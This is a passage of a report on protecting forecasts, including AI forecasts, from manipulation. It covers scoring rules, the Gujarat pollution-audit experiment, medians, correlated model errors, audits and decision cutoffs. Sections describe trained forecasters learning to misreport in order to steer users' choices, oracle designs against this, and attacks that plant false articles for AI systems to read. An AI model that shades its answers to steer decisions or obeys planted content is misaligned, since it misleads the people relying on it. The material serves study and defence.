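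Sometimes there is no accurate forecast to reward. Suppose homes in the town have a 35% chance of flooding without a barrier and 2% with one, and the ministry asks for a single figure. If the forecast is 30% or less, the ministry doesn't build and the chance is 35%. If the forecast is higher, the ministry builds and the chance is 2%, so every possible forecast is wrong.

Boeken and colleagues show that asking for two conditional forecasts, one with the barrier and one without, makes an accurate answer possible again. This works if the forecast affects flooding only through the barrier and nothing else influences both the decision and the floods. If a high forecast also leads residents to buy sandbags, the two forecasts still affect the flooding. Even when conditional forecasts remove this effect, the ministry will see the result of only one option, so the forecaster can again gain by steering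 the choice.

Boeken and colleagues also suggest rewarding only the match between the forecast, p, and the true chance, q, so that the forecaster gains no advantage from an event being predictable. In the Brier formula, this means keeping the penalty (p − q)² and leaving out q(1 − q). The user doesn't know q, but can estimate the penalty from two independent outcomes under the same forecast by subtracting each outcome from p and multiplying the differences. On average, the product equals (p − q)². This could work for a forecast that covers many similar loans, but a single bank or river provides only one outcome.

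*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

### Paying to offset a stake

If the forecaster cares about the decision as well as its score, a user who knows the size of that stake can cancel it out. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The hall's owner is related to the local weather forecaster. If the rental is worth €500 to the forecaster, the mayor can deduct that amount from the forecaster's fee when renting the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of rain, so an ordinary reward for accuracy works again.

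To set the deduction, the mayor has to know what the forecaster gains from each decision, and whether that gain depends on the weather. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's cutoff in advance, as long as the mayor promises to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, and the forecaster can check what the mayor decided.

The payments grow with the forecaster's stake in the decision. A forecaster who is free to refuse may prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor rents the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor may have to pay the forecaster €500 when the ceremony stays in the park. Likewise, the ministry might have to pay the contractor up to €40 million for an honest forecast that led it not to build. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests match the user's, whose stakes are small, or whom the user can require to give a forecast.

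Even an approximate estimate of the stake helps. Raising a forecast from 27% to 31% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016 points, so a ministry that relied on accuracy alone would have to charge €25 billion per point to outweigh a €40 million stake. If it knew the stake to within €10,000 and deducted its estimate, €6.25 million per point would be enough. The forecaster could still profit from smaller lies when the honest forecast was closer to 30%. But those lies would do less harm, because a ministry that has set its cutoff well is almost indifferent about building when the probability is near 30%. Boutilier suggests making the accuracy reward most sensitive near the cutoffs where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

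Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that when a user consults several experts without knowing their stakes, no finite budget for rewards can guarantee an undistorted decision. They also use a flood barrier as their example, but their city spends more on it as the experts' average forecast rises. The distortion that the city can't rule out grows in proportion to the experts' stakes and shrinks as the budget or the number of experts grows. Doubling how strongly spending responds to the forecast quadruples this distortion, just as doubling a market price's influence quadrupled the profit from the best push.

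Bribes are easier to stop, because the briber compares their cost with the gain. Wüthrich and colleagues show that bribery becomes unprofitable if the budget is large enough relative to the briber's potential gain and the city concentrates rewards where its decision is most sensitive.

A government could write such deductions into a contract with an AI supplier that disclosed its trading positions. Correcting for a model's own leanings would be harder, because nobody can look up how much a model favours one result over another.

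### What do systems learn from their scores?

These proofs identify the forecasts that would get the best scores, but a system trained on accuracy won't necessarily learn to make them. If it trains on questions about past events, its forecasts can't change the answers, so honest forecasts get the best score. The incentive to manipulate arises when developers train it on forecasts that people have read and acted on.

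Even then, the result depends on the training method. Suppose the event's chance is again 0.1 + 0.8p, and a system starts by forecasting 20%. The event then happens 26% of the time. If developers retrain the system to match that frequency, its next forecast is 26%, which raises the frequency to 30.8%. Further rounds of retraining move both numbers towards 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges if the world responds weakly enough to the forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other training methods, and prediction markets, also lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it.

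A system that learns by trying different forecasts and comparing its scores would instead lower its forecast until it reached 0, because each lower forecast scores better (0.196 at 20%, against 0.226 at 30%). Both methods are meant to produce accurate forecasts, but only this one rewards the system for the effects of its forecasts.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simple programs, each with 12 adjustable numbers, to forecast which of two urns was the winning type. Each program saw a ball drawn from one of the urns before it reported. The programs learned to report accurately when the user chose the favoured urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, and weighted the scores accordingly.

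When the user always took the urn with the higher forecast, some programs working alone learned to understate the urn they had no information about, so the user would choose the other one. Most still reported accurately, even though misreporting would have earned a higher reward. When three programs reported in turn, the first learned to exaggerate both forecasts and the later ones corrected the exaggeration. The final forecasts were about as accurate as before, but the first program received a much larger share of the reward.

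Wang and Pfeiffer explain that a lie too small to change the user's choice only worsens the score, so a program that learns through small adjustments may never discover a lie that improves it. In the earlier example with options A and B, where a lower score is better, lowering the forecast for A from 60% to 11% doubles the expected score from 0.24 to 0.48. The user switches to B only when the forecast for A drops below 10%, and the expected score then falls to 0.09. A language model that could work out how its users make decisions might go straight to a lie that works. This is conjecture, since the programs Wang and Pfeiffer discuss could not reason.

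### Designs for an honest oracle

Some AI safety researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. They hope it would be safer than a system that pursues goals in the world, but an oracle whose goal was to score well could still pursue that goal through its answers.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. The developers hide a small, random share of the answers, wait to see what happens, and score only those. An answer that people read can't affect the score, so the oracle has no reason to influence its readers.

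As a result, the oracle forecasts a world in which nobody has seen its answer. Suppose an event has a 30% chance if no forecast is published, and a chance of 0.1 + 0.8p if a forecast of p is published. The oracle forecasts 30%, and publishing this raises the chance to 34%. Such a forecast may suit a health ministry that wants to know how bad an epidemic will get unless someone acts. It is less useful to a bank's customers who want to know whether their money is safe now that everyone has read the forecast.

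Scoring only hidden answers also makes training slow. If the draw hides 1% of them, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. The incentive argument is sound as long as the hidden answers stay hidden, but it can't settle whether an advanced system trained this way would stop trying to influence its readers.

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, suggested making two forecasters compete, so that each receives its rival's Brier score minus its own. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances of options A and B, and the user picks whichever option receives the highest single forecast. If one says 5% for A and the other says 60%, the user picks A, and whichever forecaster is honest expects to win by 0.30 points. If both are honest, neither can gain by lying.

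Hudson proved that this competition removes the incentive to steer the choice, so the user can always take the best option and doesn't need to choose at random. Hudson also trained models in a toy environment, where competition made forecasts more accurate and could undo manipulation that the models had already learned. These results don't show that competition would work with large language models. Two copies of the same model might also share a mistake, and competition would then neither reward nor penalize either copy for it.

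In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change, a system they call Scientist AI. One part would generate possible explanations of the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. Training would reward the system for following the evidence and the laws of probability, not for what happened after people read its answers. It would therefore not reward the system for reporting 0 just because that made an event easier to predict.

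No one has yet shown that training could produce a powerful system with no goals of its own. Developers might also bring the problem back by accident if they compared several versions on live questions and kept the one with the best score. This would favour any version whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable, even if none of the versions was trying to.

Even a forecaster without goals would need to know which question to answer. In the bank example, any of the three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, would prove accurate if the newspaper published it. The evidence about the bank doesn't make any of them more correct than the others, so someone has to decide how the system should choose.

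## Which defences work, and which carry over to AI forecasts?

Rewarding accuracy can't stop a contractor from planting a false article, or an official from asking again until they get the answer they want, so those problems need other defences. The best-tested of these comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

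### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required yearly audits from many of its most polluting plants since 1996. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, much as borrowers hire and pay rating agencies. They paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do carefully, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to new rules for two years.

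1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated one in five of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured a sample of the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. The auditors' readings clustered just below the cutoff, as expected from the cost argument.

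Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. However, the fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty comparison plants also account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations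 if their readings are capped.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still put 39% of the smoke readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. In both groups, about three in ten plants failed to submit an audit in any given year.

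Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then. A blog post, *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), argues that weak agencies can't keep up a system of double checks without enthusiastic researchers to run it.

### The same arrangement for AI forecasts

A ministry that buys AI forecasts could copy most of this.

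1. An independent office writes the question about the river and records it before anyone sees a forecast.
2. The office draws one supplier at random from an approved panel, and keeps the name private until the answer arrives.
3. A pool that all ministries pay into gives the supplier a flat fee, whatever the answer.
4. For one question in five, which the office also draws at random, a second team makes its own forecast from its own research.
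5. Suppliers that do well against these checks, and against later events, earn more.

The first step has no equivalent in Gujarat, where the regulator had already fixed what auditors measured. Customers of AI forecasters can reword a question until they like the answer, so choosing the supplier at random would achieve little if the ministry still controlled the wording.

The fourth step is harder than it was in Gujarat, where a college could measure the same chimney. Nobody can measure a 27% chance, so the office has to check it against another forecast. This can still expose a biased supplier much faster than waiting for floods. Suppose the supplier and the second team both make random errors of about five points. An exaggeration of four points would then reach two standard errors after about 13 comparisons, or 65 questions if the office checks one in five. Detecting the same exaggeration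 by comparing the supplier's forecasts with actual floods would take about 500 cases.

That calculation requires the second team to be unbiased and its errors to be independent. Paying suppliers to agree with that team also tempts them to guess the conventional answer or copy a market price, so outcomes should count for more wherever they are known soon enough.

This design is a proposal, and no forecasting system has been tested this way. It would mainly address capture and shopping. A contractor who could no longer influence the choice of supplier might publish false articles instead, which any supplier could find. Pressure could also shift to the office that runs the draw, which would need better protection than Hungary's fiscal council had. A ministry that expected an unwelcome forecast might not ask for one, just as some Gujarat plants submitted no audit.

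### Limiting the weight of any one source

Financial benchmarks have to combine many prices, some from traders with a stake in the result. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) model the best way to weight those prices when the person setting the benchmark can't punish manipulators.

The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) summarises an early version of a method for weighting trades in a benchmark. Tiny trades should get almost no weight, because anyone can afford to lose money on one. The weight should rise with the size of the trade and then level off, so that one very large trade can't dominate. Even the best weights leave some manipulation, because removing every incentive to cheat would waste too much honest information. The aim is the smallest total error, as it is when deliberately relying less on a report.

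Levelling off the weights stops working if traders can secretly split one large order into many small ones. Duffie and Dworczak's working paper shows that the best simple choice is then to weight each price by the volume traded, so that traders gain nothing by splitting orders.

If an AI forecaster limits the weight of each document, a manipulator can easily get around the limit by publishing the same claim on a dozen sites. The limit should therefore apply to each original source, however many pages repeat its claim. Tracing a claim to its origin is difficult when a language model has rewritten every copy. The strongest combination of defences in *One Fabrication Is Enough* failed against 16 altered copies.

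Taking the median is a simpler way to limit the influence of any one forecast. The seven honest flood forecasts in the earlier example were 20%, 22%, 25%, 27%, 28%, 30% and 33%.

| Forecasts changed to 85%, starting with the lowest | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% |
| One | 36% | 28% |
| Three | 53% | 33% |
| Four | 62% | 85% |

If three of the seven forecasts are corrupted, the median can't rise above the highest honest forecast, but if four are, the manipulator can choose the median. When the median is near a cutoff, fewer than four may be enough to change the decision. In this example, three false forecasts raise it to 33%, which is enough to get the flood barrier built.

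In Lu and Zhang's tests, taking a median nearly stopped one false article but not five.

### When several forecasters count as one

Seven forecasters give much less protection if the same mistake or the same false article misleads them all. A formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the size of the group and r is the average correlation between its members' errors. If r is 0.2, seven forecasters are worth about three. If r is 0.7, they are worth 1.35, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.43.

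In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues measured this correlation among AI traders. Ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, in a market that used Hanson's rule. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The answer the market favoured was right 68% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70%), and using 40 copies didn't help. Across four families of models the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten traders worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

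Much of the similarity came from training models to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this training, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Developers train most commercial models in a similar way, so buying from several companies may add less variety than it seems to. However, the questions came from a quiz about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake.

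Evidence from real forecasts supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

That comparison probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, and a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 10% chance would have identical errors if the event occurred. The models Spiro tested were also old and couldn't search for news, but newer models may be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which errors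 were more correlated among more capable models.

Taking a vote can even be worse than trusting one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Forecasting models built by people can also share errors. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining COVID-19 forecasts reduced error by 34% in one example, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have reduced it by 97%.

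A buyer can look for models whose forecasts differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic, searched for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it disagreed with the others more often. With so few questions, the exact figures are uncertain.

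Even very different models will fail together if they read the same false article. Suppose seven systems each have a 90% chance of finding it, roughly the rate for the large systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. If their searches are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least four will find it. Four are enough to control the median if they all rely on the article. Giving each system a separate set of documents would force the manipulator to place several articles.

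A shared market price has the same effect. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on the same benchmark had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. If seven systems all rely on the same price, manipulating it moves every forecast and therefore the median. Using a price averaged over several hours, like the averages that now settle Polymarket's Bitcoin bets, would make brief manipulation less effective, but the seven forecasts would still share one source.

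### Signed sources and data that outsiders can't write

Lu and Zhang defeated the list of approved publishers they tested by forging a publisher's label. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The publisher signs each article with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures are standard technology, but Lu and Zhang proposed them without testing them on a forecasting system.

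A signature proves where a claim came from but not whether it is true. If the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport had signed its readings, it would have signed the false ones too, and the Institute for the Study of War could have signed its altered map. Requiring signatures might also exclude the small local newspaper with the best information about the river, and with fewer documents in the system, each would have more influence. Manipulators would shift to pressuring reporters and editors and tampering with instruments.

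The ministry could instead rely more on data that the contractor can't easily change, such as its own unpublished gauge readings, satellite images of flooded fields or insurance claims. Such data exposed false official figures in Argentina and China. Suppose the ministry combines a forecast from its own data with one from the open web, and gives the web forecast a fifth of the weight. A false article that raises the web forecast by 13 points then raises the combined forecast by only 2.6 points, from 27% to 29.6%. A large gap between the two forecasts would also warn the ministry of possible manipulation.

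Using private data makes it harder for outsiders to check the forecast and gives more power to whoever controls the data. Gujarat now collects live pollution readings directly from sensors at many plants. J-PAL reports that plants in Surat cut emissions by 20% to 30% under a permit-trading scheme that uses these readings. A direct feed prevents auditors from inventing readings, but the sensor is still on the plant's premises, where the plant could tamper with it. Private data could plausibly help protect AI forecasts from manipulation, but the evidence for this comes from other fields.

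### Records and outside audits

If officials can keep asking the model until they like the answer, the ministry needs a record of every attempt. A useful record would include the exact question, the model's version and instructions, copies of the documents it read and every probability it gave. If someone later discovers that one of the articles it read was false, the ministry can rerun the forecast without it and see whether the decision would have changed.

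The office could publish a short digital fingerprint of each record on the day it creates the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. Officials could then keep a forecast confidential until after the decision and still prove that they hadn't rewritten it.

Public records have already helped people study AI forecasters. Dominus could compare AI forecasts with market prices only because ForecastBench publishes both. But Dominus didn't have the systems' instructions and documents, and so couldn't tell which systems had copied the market price. Even complete records don't guarantee detection. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor had them and still missed many slanted analyses.

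Records don't include questions asked outside the official system. For $8, an official could test different wordings of a question on a private account and submit only the one that produced the answer they wanted. Having an independent office write the questions would remove most of the benefit of doing this.

An outside auditor could test the supplier's model with paired questions like those that revealed some models' bias towards their makers. The Gujarat results suggest that the supplier shouldn't choose or pay the auditor, who would otherwise have the same conflict of interest that pollution auditors had under the old system. They also suggest that the auditor should run some tests unannounced through ordinary customer accounts, so that the supplier can't substitute a less biased version of the model.

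Unannounced audits of commercial forecasters are still a proposal, and they could miss a bias triggered only by something rare, such as the name of a particular river.

### Human review

Many experts want a person to make the final decision. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before officials act on a prediction (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that forecasting should add to intelligence analysts' existing methods rather than replace them. These views about responsibility are reasonable, but neither source tests whether reviewers notice manipulation.

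The closest experiments are discouraging. Expert panels approved most of the AI-written studies in which agents reached the conclusions they had been told to believe. In a laboratory market, managers who suspected manipulation often rejected good prices. A reviewer who reads only a well-written explanation is unlikely to find one false report among 212 sources.

Reviewers would do better with a narrower job. The system could list the three documents that changed its forecast most, and the reviewer could call the hydrologist quoted in each one to check that the person exists. This would take an hour or two, which is reasonable for an important decision but too slow for a program that acts on thousands of forecasts a day.

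A human reviewer may also be less independent of the AI than they seem. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus users began copying AI models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions open at the time, users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth could account for all of this shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't settle whether users copied the models. Spiro also found that people's errors across subject areas resembled the models' errors even before ChatGPT, though this is weak evidence because it covers only five areas. If people and models share misconceptions, a reviewer may approve a wrong forecast because it sounds right.

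Review would also give a manipulator someone new to bribe or threaten, as the bettors threatened Emanuel Fabian.

### Limiting what a forecast can decide

All these defences make a forecast harder to manipulate. The ministry can also reduce what anyone gains from manipulating it by changing how it uses the forecast.

It could treat the forecast as advice instead of letting it trigger the decision. In the earlier example, this cut the contractor's gain from €40 million to €4 million for a four-point push. The US Congress tried something similar when it removed credit ratings from federal rules. But giving officials more discretion makes them more worth lobbying and lets them ignore honest forecasts they dislike.

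Another option is a graded response. Suppose the ministry builds nothing at a forecast of 20%, a full barrier at 40%, and a proportionally smaller one in between. The contractor's profit then rises by €2 million per point, so a push from 27% to 31% is worth €8 million instead of €40 million.

The graded response doesn't reduce the total reward for manipulation, but it spreads the reward across more rivers, which makes each push easier to deter. If 100 rivers have forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a cutoff at 30% means that four-point pushes pay on four rivers and are worth €160 million in total. With the graded response, they pay on 24 rivers for the same total. If auditors catch one manipulator in twenty, a penalty of €160 million is then enough to deter a four-point push, compared with €800 million under the cutoff. A 13-point push would still be worth up to €26 million, so the ministry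 would also have to watch for large jumps.

Pollution audits in Gujarat offer indirect evidence on graded penalties. The regulator used its most severe measures in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. When auditors became more honest, the dirtiest plants cut pollution most and those near the limit hardly changed. Plants evidently responded to the size of the likely penalty. Yet auditors under the old rules bunched their readings just below the legal limit, so graded penalties won't prevent bunching if a formal cutoff remains.

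The ministry could also keep its cutoff secret. If the contractor knows only that the cutoff is between 20% and 40%, with every value equally likely, a four-point push has a one in five chance of changing the decision, so the push is again worth €8 million on average. Unlike a graded response, a secret cutoff works for a project that the ministry can't build in part.

Keeping the cutoff secret makes it harder to hold the ministry to account. A town that doesn't get a barrier can't tell whether officials followed their own rule or invented a cutoff after seeing the forecast. The contractor also has a reason to bribe someone who knows the cutoff. And if the ministry publishes its forecasts and decisions, outsiders will gradually work it out.

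The ministry can keep most of the benefit by publishing the range and drawing the cutoff at random, in public, once the forecast is final. Nobody can then sell the cutoff in advance, and the town can check the result. This is a form of randomised decision, so officials must be willing to accept a cutoff that leads to an awkward decision. Gujarat's repeat checks used the same principle, since auditors knew that one in five readings would be checked on a second visit but not which ones.

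None of these limits has had a direct test on decisions that use AI forecasts.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Best evidence | What it leaves open | Fit to AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks | Field experiment by Duflo and colleagues: false reports of compliance fell by about 80% | False articles that every supplier reads; pressure on whoever runs the draw | Good, but untested; someone independent must write the questions |
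| Averaging a price over time | Late trades rarely overturned Polymarket's Bitcoin bets after it began averaging | A push that lasts for the whole period | Good for systems that read market prices; untested there |
| Data that outsiders can't easily change | Online prices exposed Argentina's false inflation figures | Tampering by whoever controls the data | Good where such data exist; untested |
| Median of several forecasts | Lu and Zhang: nearly stopped one false article, but not five | Shared sources, training and prices; small shifts near a cutoff | Tested; useful if the forecasts are really independent |
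| Approved publishers and signatures | Lu and Zhang: a list blocked unknown sites but failed against forged labels | False claims from genuine publishers; tampered instruments | Lists tested; signatures only proposed |
| Full records and outside audits | Public records let Dominus compare forecasts with prices; paired questions revealed bias in models | Questions asked off the record; biases with a rare trigger | Very good, because a program can be run again; unannounced audits only proposed |
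| Human review | Mostly expert opinion; reviewers approved most slanted AI studies | Persuasive explanations; bribes and threats | Useful for checking key sources in a few large decisions |
| Advice instead of automatic triggers | Theory, and experience with credit ratings | Lobbying of officials; neglect of honest forecasts | Easy to adopt; untested |
| Graded responses | Theory, with indirect support from Gujarat | Smaller gains from manipulation, but in more cases | Good where a decision can be made in part; untested |
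| Secret or randomly drawn cutoffs | Theory | Leaks and lost accountability if secret; awkward results if random | A public draw is better than a secret rule; untested |
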